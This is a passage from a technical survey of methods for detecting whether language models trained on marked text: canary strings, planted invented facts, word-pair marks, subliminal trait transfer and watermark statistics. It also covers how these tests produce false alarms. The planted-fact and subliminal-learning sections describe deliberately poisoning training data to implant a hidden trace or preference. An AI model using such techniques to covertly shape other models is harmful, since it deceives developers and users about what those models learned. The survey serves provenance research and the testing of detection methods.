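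Filters that look for the questions can also miss them. Liu and colleagues point out that developers define a match differently. For GPT-4, a match was 50 shared characters, and for Llama 3 it was eight shared tokens. A thoroughly reworded question could go undetected under both definitions.

A model's failure to reproduce a canary string proves even less. The developer may have removed every page with the string but kept pages that copied the questions without it. The model may also have learned the string too weakly to write it out, in which case the model's loss on the string would be more informative.

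### Invented facts

Cui, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge*, planted an invented fact instead of a string. Their main example is a fictitious dessert called Heritage Pie. A language model invented the name and listed 50 candidates for each of the pie's attributes. The researchers drew one candidate at random from each list and got Argentina, pheasant, okra and papaya. Another model then wrote many different documents about the pie, each mentioning these attributes.

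The test works like the one for random strings. The tester compares the suspect model's loss on the planted fact with its loss on 1,000 alternatives, such as a Heritage Pie that comes from France and contains turkey. A model that did not train on the documents should not have systematically lower loss on the version the owner drew at random.

In small models trained on 100 million tokens, the fact became detectable with 256 or more documents, which made up less than 0.1% of the data. Facts with more attributes were easier to detect. Repeating one document left a stronger trace than varying the wording, but the gap narrowed as the number of documents grew.

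Cui and colleagues then continued pretraining OLMo-7B, which had already trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. They used 100 million more tokens and 1,000 documents about the pie. The model's loss on the planted fact was 5.4 standard deviations below its average loss on the alternatives. After they fine-tuned the model to answer trivia questions, the gap was still 4.6 standard deviations.

They also tested the fine-tuned model with questions alone, which requires only closed access. The model was asked about each attribute 100 times and answered correctly 76.5% of the time on average. They report this as 15.8 standard deviations above random guessing, which on a normal curve would mean a p-value of about 10⁻⁵⁶. That overstates the evidence, because four lists of 50 candidates allow only 6.25 million possible pies, and an owner who draws one at random will match a model's existing preferences by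 chance about once in 6.25 million times. The p-value therefore can't be lower than about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, which is still strong evidence.

The model has to retain a link between the name and its attributes, and it can express that link in words that appear in none of the documents. This is compatible with the finding that paraphrases add little to memorization, because Shilov and colleagues measured how well a model memorizes one particular wording. A model can learn where a pie comes from without memorizing any sentence about it.

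Varied wording also helps the fact survive filtering. Cui and colleagues planted 25 documents about the pie in a sample of web text and ran a 50-token filter. The longest repeated phrase, "The Heritage Pie is a", was far too short to trigger it. The same filter removed about half of the copies of an identical 100-token passage. Ten-character random strings were also too short for the filter, but they stood out in a second test, which looked for sequences that were both unusually frequent and hard for another model to predict. The identical passage stood out in that test too, while the documents about the pie looked like ordinary text.

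In the OLMo experiment, the planted documents came at the very end of pretraining and made up around half a per cent of that stage, a far higher share than any one website would have in a full corpus. The fine-tuning was also a single pass through one set of trivia questions, and the test questions used the same format. Training a commercial chatbot involves much more, which could weaken the link or teach the model to answer that it has never heard of Heritage Pie. Another drawback is that the method works by spreading false information, although Cui and colleagues suggest hiding the documents from human visitors.

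### Word pairs

Huang and colleagues wanted a mark that neither adds false content nor needs access to a model's probabilities. Their mark uses pairs of words that have to appear in the same text, but not necessarily side by side, so it does not depend on any n-gram.

The owner takes the words ranked between 50th and 500th by frequency in a data set and draws 250 random pairs of them as the secret key. GPT-5 then finds questions that contain only one word of a pair. It either adds the missing word or removes the one that is there, as long as the question's meaning and correct answer stay the same. For example, it reworded "Which activity would help protect the natural habitats of animals?" to ask about an "action by people on the planet", with "wildlife" in place of "animals". Three rounds of this added about 2.5 words per question and removed about 3.3.

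Huang and colleagues tested a suspect model by asking it 20,000 times to generate a question. For every pair of words, they calculated how strongly the presence of one word in an output correlated with the presence of the other, and subtracted the same correlation in the original data set. They then counted the pairs with a difference of at least 0.03.

The p-value comes from the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws from a deck without replacement. Let N be the number of possible pairs, K the number that reach the threshold, d the number in the secret key and X the number in the key that reach the threshold. If the model never trained on the marked data, the key is just a random handful of d cards from a deck of N in which K are red. The p-value is the probability of getting at least X red cards:

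p = Σ C(K, i) × C(N − K, d − i) / C(N, d), summed over i from X to d

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. In an invented example, 10,000 of 100,000 pairs reach the threshold. A random key of 250 pairs should then contain about 25 of them. If the actual key contains 40, the p-value is about 0.002.

The only random part of this calculation is the draw of the key. The calculation therefore holds even if the model's outputs are repetitive or its word choices depend on each other. Either can invalidate a test that treats tokens as independent coin tosses.

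The experiments covered four models and three sets of exam questions, with five keys for each combination, for a total of 60 runs. Each model was fine-tuned for three epochs on 1,000 marked questions. At a threshold of 0.05, about three detections would be expected by chance. The word-pair test detected the marked data in 58 of the 60 runs, TRACE, which uses the SynthID-Text watermark, in 36, and counting green tokens in the output in 10. The table gives the median p-values for ARC-Challenge, one of the three question sets.

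| Model | Word pairs, output | TRACE, output | Green list, output | Green list, reading mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.002 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.014 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.002 | 0.39 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The settings put the green-list watermark at a disadvantage. Its boost δ was only 1, compared with 3 in the experiments by Sander and colleagues, and the rephrasing model wrote at a temperature of 0.5, which reduces the key's influence. The output tests scored around 100,000 tokens or fewer, while Sander and colleagues used 1.5 million. The comparison shows that word pairs work better on small data sets with light editing, but a stronger watermark and more output might well narrow the gap.

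Word pairs also remain detectable after edits. When Huang and colleagues deleted 30% of the words from one marked data set, the reading-mode p-value for Llama-3-8B rose from 5 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.06, while the word-pair p-value was 0.007. This makes sense because deleting a word affects only the pairs it belongs to.

The edits barely affected the questions' usefulness as a benchmark. They changed model scores by about 0.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1 to 2.5 points for the two word-choice watermarks and more than 5 for Unicode lookalikes.

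In a real training run, the marked questions would be a small part of the data, so Huang and colleagues mixed the ARC-Challenge questions with 10,000, 20,000 or 50,000 unmarked abstracts of scientific papers. The table shows median p-values by the share of fine-tuning tokens that were marked.

| Model | 100% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.008 | 0.044 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
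| Llama-3-8B | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 | 0.014 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.009 | 0.021 | 0.19 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0004 | 0.024 | 0.048 |

The two larger models still showed the signal at 0.7%, though Gemma-2-9B only barely did. This is a good result for a test that uses only generated text, but the unmarked text consisted of abstracts, which teach a model little about how to phrase an exam question. When asked for one, the model can still follow the patterns of the marked set. Unmarked exam questions would probably dilute the signal more. Huang and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and left pretraining for future work.

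The signal appears in answers to a very general prompt asking for a question, and other wordings of the prompt worked about as well. This makes it closer to a watermark in ordinary output than a signal that a tester has to ask for by name. However, it can only be detected statistically, across thousands of texts (5,000 were enough in one test).

### Subliminal learning

A model can also pick up a trait from text that has no apparent connection to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the fine-tuning.

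The effect usually disappeared if the teacher and the student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers don't contain general information about owls. Cloud and colleagues' explanation is that if both models start with the same weights, a small change that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, so the student picks up the preference for owls too. They prove a version of this for a single small training step.

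The trait can carry over without any n-gram from the numbers reappearing. But the effect requires a shared base model, so it is a poor way to mark web pages, whose owners can't know which models will train on them. It is more relevant when a developer fine-tunes one version of a model on another version's output, because filtering the text may not remove the trait.

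## When a detected signal can be trusted

A p-value is correct only if a model that never trained on the watermarked text scores as the null hypothesis assumes. The reuse of short n-grams lets a watermark carry over, but it can also break this assumption and make it look as if such a model had trained on watermarked text.

### Repetition and copying

The key assigns each tuple's colour only once, so counting a tuple every time it appears is like tossing a coin once and writing down the result fifty times. Because the colour is as likely to be red as green, repetition doesn't favour high scores over low ones, but it makes extreme scores of both kinds more common. If every scored tuple appears ten times, a z of 3 or more occurs by chance in about one test in six, instead of about one in 740.

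Copying from the prompt is a more serious problem because it consistently raises the score. Testers often prompt a suspect model with watermarked text to bring out what it has learned. This text contains extra green tokens, so a model that repeats part of its prompt will repeat some of them, whatever it trained on. In an extreme case, the watermarked prompt asks the model to repeat a sentence.

Sander and colleagues use two rules to prevent these false alarms:

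1. Count each scored tuple only once, however often it appears.
2. Don't score a token if its window already appeared in the text the model was responding to. With closed access, this means skipping windows that occur in the marked prompt. In reading mode, it means skipping windows that occurred earlier in the same passage.

They illustrate the second rule with the passage "Weather forecast: The weather is nice. The weather is nice." When the model reaches the second "The weather is", it will probably predict "nice" simply because it has just read that word, and "nice" may be green.

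The rules were checked on a model whose fine-tuning data had no watermark, with about a million tokens scored per run. A valid test would give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, averaging 0.5.

| Access | Average p-value, both rules | Average p-value, first rule only |
|---|---|---|
| Open (reading mode) | 0.46 | 0.053 |
| Closed (generated text) | 0.42 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

The paper labels the last column "without de-duplication", but those runs still counted each tuple only once. Dropping the second rule alone produced overwhelming evidence of watermarked training data in a model that had not been trained on any.

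A small amount of text copied from prompts can produce a very low p-value. With γ = 0.25 and a million scored tokens, a p-value of 10⁻³⁰ requires about 5,000 more green tokens than expected. If half the copied tokens are green, 20,000 of them, or 2% of the total, are enough.

Even with both rules, the averages are slightly below 0.5. Sander and colleagues suspect that some dependence remains between shorter n-grams, but chance could also explain a gap this small. They varied the keys and texts but used a single fine-tuned model, so the check doesn't show how much the results vary between models.

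### Text chosen for its score

These rules don't help if the owner selected the marked text from several drafts. WaterMax, a watermark from 2024, generates several short continuations without any bias, then keeps the one with the most green tokens.

Suppose the text so far is "The weather today was", and the two drafts are "cold and wet" and "warm and dry". Under the key, "wet" is red after "cold and", and "dry" is green after "warm and", so WaterMax keeps "warm and dry". A tester later feeds "The weather today was warm and" to an innocent model, which predicts "dry" because it is a natural continuation. The prediction is green only because of how WaterMax selected the text. It would probably have discarded this draft if "dry" had been red, so the windows that remain in the text tend to be ones whose natural continuation is green.

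An ordinary green-list watermark avoids this bias because the program has already written "warm and" before it looks up the green list for that window. Fernandez and colleagues compared the methods by rephrasing 300 excerpts from Dickens and running the reading-mode test on about 100,000 marked tokens per method.

| How the program marked the text | p-value for an innocent model |
|---|---|
| Green list, random sampling | 0.93 |
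| Green list, beam search | 0.76 |
| WaterMax | 0.000001 |

If the green list covers half the vocabulary, the WaterMax result means that about 50.8% of predictions are green instead of 50%. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that WaterMax is unsuitable for this kind of test. The Gumbel-max rule and SynthID-Text should be safe because they also choose one token at a time. Beam search compares whole continuations, so it could in principle cause the same bias, but there was no sign of it in this test.

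### Drawing the key at random

Copied prompts and WaterMax both cause false alarms because the tester's input to the suspect model depends on the key. The model's output can then depend on the key even if its training data did not.

If nothing the model has seen depends on the key, a tester can guarantee the false alarm rate without assuming anything about how people or models write. The tester holds the model's output fixed, however odd or repetitive it is, and measures how often a random key would give it a score as high as the real key does. If the owner also drew the real key at random, it is no different from the other random keys, so it has a 1% chance of scoring in the top 1%.

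Huang and colleagues prove this for their word-pair test, for any type of model, training procedure or decoding method. The guarantee holds even if the tester sets the detection threshold after seeing the output, provided the choice doesn't use the key. They also tried 1,000 random keys on two models that had not trained on marked data, and the false alarm rate generally stayed at or just below the stated level.

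The gradient test by Chang and colleagues uses the same principle when it compares the real key with 999 decoys. Its p-value cannot be lower than 0.001 because the real key is one of only 1,000. The binomial formula for green tokens avoids this limit by giving the same result as trying every possible key, but only if each tuple counts once, so that each colour is a separate random draw.

The guarantee applies to the draw of the key, but an owner draws one key and may use it for years. Fernandez and colleagues warn that a particular key may happen to favour common phrases, which could raise the green share of ordinary text from 50% to, say, 50.5%. The error is harmless in a short text but not in a long one:

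| Tokens scored | Expected z | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.16 |
| 100,000 | 3.2 | 0.0008 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ |

Counting each tuple once limits the problem, since even the most common phrase adds at most one green token. With an ideal hash function, a green share of 50.5% across a million different tuples would be almost impossible by chance. But different models write many of the same phrases, so an unlucky key can still cause false alarms in repeated tests.

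Fernandez and colleagues therefore tried 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts and kept the one whose p-values were spread most evenly. The texts were only about 200 tokens long, too short to reveal a shift of half a percentage point reliably. Their second check, on 1.5 million Wikipedia articles, is more reassuring because the chosen keys produced false alarms at the expected rate.

A test that relies on assumptions about language instead of a random key can detect a watermark that isn't there. Sander and colleagues ran the published code for an older watermark, which replaces words with synonyms, on unwatermarked text. The p-value was 0.76 for 10 lines, 0.16 for 100, 2 × 10⁻⁷ for 500 and 9 × 10⁻¹³ for 1,000. The test assumes that each synonym has a fixed frequency in natural text, and errors in that assumption add up as the amount of text grows.

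### Comparing published and withheld versions

Some tests compare how well a model predicts different versions of the same text. *STAMP Your Content* (Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi, 2025) describes a test in which a Llama 3 model rephrases each document several times, using a green-list watermark with a different key each time. The owner publishes one version and withholds the others.

To test a model, the owner subtracts its average perplexity on each document's withheld versions from its perplexity on the published version. If the model trained on the published versions, most of the differences should be negative. A paired t-test computes a p-value from the average difference and how much the differences vary.

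Comparing the published version with other versions from the same rephrasing process is fairer than comparing it with the human original, because language models tend to assign higher probability to text written by other language models. Even a model that wasn't trained on the published version might predict it more easily than the original.

STAMP can detect very small amounts of text in training data. Rastogi and colleagues trained Pythia-1B on another 6.7 billion tokens that included four benchmarks, once each. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data, and STAMP's p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶. In 12 checks with data the models had not trained on, the lowest p-value was 0.07.

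Huang and colleagues found that STAMP can raise more false alarms than it should. They drew 1,000 random sets of keys and tested models that had not trained on any of the versions. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the false alarm rate reached 15.8% at a threshold of 5%.

This is probably because the t-test treats every document as separate evidence, although the owner drew the keys only once for the whole data set. If the published key favours wording that is easy for the suspect model to predict, the same advantage recurs across documents. That check used eight withheld versions, so the published one will be the easiest of the nine to predict about one time in nine by chance. STAMP allows an owner to use different keys for each document, which should largely solve the problem because each document would then have its own independent draw.

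Rastogi and colleagues also limit the most extreme 5% of the differences so that a few unusual documents don't dominate the result. Huang and colleagues found that limiting them made false alarms more common, because it moved the average difference below zero for every model and data set they tried. A negative difference counts as evidence of training.

The 12 clean results don't rule out an inflated false alarm rate. Even if the rate were 15.8%, 12 independent checks would all come out clean about one time in eight. However, Huang and colleagues were comparing STAMP with their own method, and they used a much smaller model to rephrase the text.

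SPECTRA, a method by Shetty and colleagues, avoids storing withheld versions. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each document, and a second model scores each paraphrase's predictability from its least predictable tokens. SPECTRA favours paraphrases that score close to the original and balances higher-scoring choices against lower-scoring ones. If it always chose a higher-scoring paraphrase, the published text would test as training data even on a model that had never been trained on it. WaterMax has much the same problem.

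SPECTRA then compares how the suspect model and the scoring model score the published text and the original. The scoring model stands in for the suspect model as it was before training on the text. Shetty and colleagues report no false alarms, and p-values at least a billion times smaller for data used in training than for other data.

However, a random draw doesn't guarantee that the scoring model is a good substitute. The paper used a Pythia model, whose training data predates ChatGPT. A newer model trained on a lot of chatbot text may predict a chatbot's paraphrases unusually well, and the test could then wrongly indicate that it had trained on the published text.

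### Different tokenizers

A mismatch between tokenizers can hide a real signal. *ByteMark* (Wang and Li, 2026) compares how six tokenizers split the same words. Qwen2.5's keeps "watermark" whole, GPT-Neo's splits it into "water" and "mark", and TinyLlama's splits it into "wat", "erm" and "ark". All six treat "model" as one token, but each gives it a different number, and the hash function uses these numbers. A detector with the wrong tokenizer therefore reads different tuples and looks up unrelated green lists.

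Wang and Li tested five token-based watermarks, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on human texts. Detection rates were between 96.5% and 100% with the right tokenizer, but between 0.6% and 5.9% with others. A tester can try several tokenizers, but each attempt is another chance of a false alarm. With six tokenizers, each at a 1% false-alarm rate, between 5.4% and 5.8% of human texts set off at least one alarm. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the tester would have to set the rate for each tokenizer to one-sixth of 1%.

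Mismatched tokenizers are a smaller problem when testing what a trained model writes, because the owner can split the text with the watermark's own tokenizer. Reading mode is harder because the suspect model predicts tokens from its own vocabulary. According to Huang and colleagues, the benchmark study by Sander and others therefore scored only positions where the two tokenizers line up and the predicted token exists in both vocabularies. This keeps the tuples intact but leaves fewer to count. The word-pair test avoids the problem because it uses whole words.

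ByteMark defines the watermark on bytes, the numbers that computers use to store text. In the UTF-8 standard, an unaccented English letter takes one byte, "é" takes two, and most Chinese characters take three.

1. The key and the last few bytes of the text give every possible next byte a random-looking number between 0 and 1.
2. The program scores each candidate token by averaging the numbers for its bytes, moving the window along one byte at a time.
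3. It raises the logits of the highest-scoring tokens and samples as usual.
4. The detector averages the numbers for all the bytes in a text, counting each combination of window and next byte once. The average should be about 0.5 without the watermark and higher with it.

The detector needs only the text, the key and the public rules. It found the watermark in 99.3% to 99.6% of marked texts, whichever model wrote them. It also worked when three models with different tokenizers took turns writing one text. Adding the watermark slowed generation by less than 3%.

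Wang and Li focus on detecting marked text, not on models later trained on it. If the window covers only a few bytes, the scored sequences will be shorter than many words and will recur constantly, so the bias might carry over easily to a model trained on the text. But because Wang and Li propose that all participating companies share one key, a trace in that model would show that it had trained on some company's marked text, but not which company's.

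### What a positive result proves

If a test is valid and its p-value is low enough, chance is not a plausible explanation, and the model almost certainly trained on text that depends on the key. The result does not show how that text got into the training data or whether the developer knew about it.

Sander and colleagues mention that workers hired to write training examples sometimes use ChatGPT, so a developer who pays for human writing may receive chatbot text instead. Users also post chatbot answers on websites and in public data sets. A model could even pick up a trace of the watermark from another model trained on marked text. The chatbot's owner can narrow down the possibilities by giving each customer a separate key. A positive result for one key would then point to text that the chatbot wrote for that customer, although the customer may have passed it on.

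The p-value also doesn't show how much marked text the model trained on, because it depends heavily on the number of tokens scored, so the green share is more informative. Even a strong trace does not prove that the marked text came from the key's owner, because anyone who steals or cracks the key can produce text with the same mark.

### Accidental exposure

Innocent explanations for a detected signal are becoming more plausible as marked text becomes more common. Kanchwala notes in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that the EU's AI Act requires marking only where it is technically feasible. The effects reach beyond the EU, with Anthropic watermarking Claude's output worldwide since August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*.

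Some watermarked text is mostly written by people. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, reports that Claude's watermark also appears in text that Claude only proofread, which the Act exempts. A person could write an essay, ask Claude to correct it and post it online, and another company might then train a model on the watermarked essay. Kanchwala reports that, according to Anthropic, the watermark survives copying and some editing, but that detection may fail on short or factual passages.

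Developers can try to filter marked text out of their training data. Fernandez and colleagues cite a 2011 watermark for machine translations, which Google Translate presumably used to keep its own output out of later training data. But to filter out a rival's marked text this way, a developer needs the rival's key or detector.

Models trained on recent web pages may carry faint traces of several companies' watermarks. A company that accuses a rival of distillation would then have to show a stronger trace than ordinary web text leaves, and no one seems to have measured how strong that ordinary trace is.
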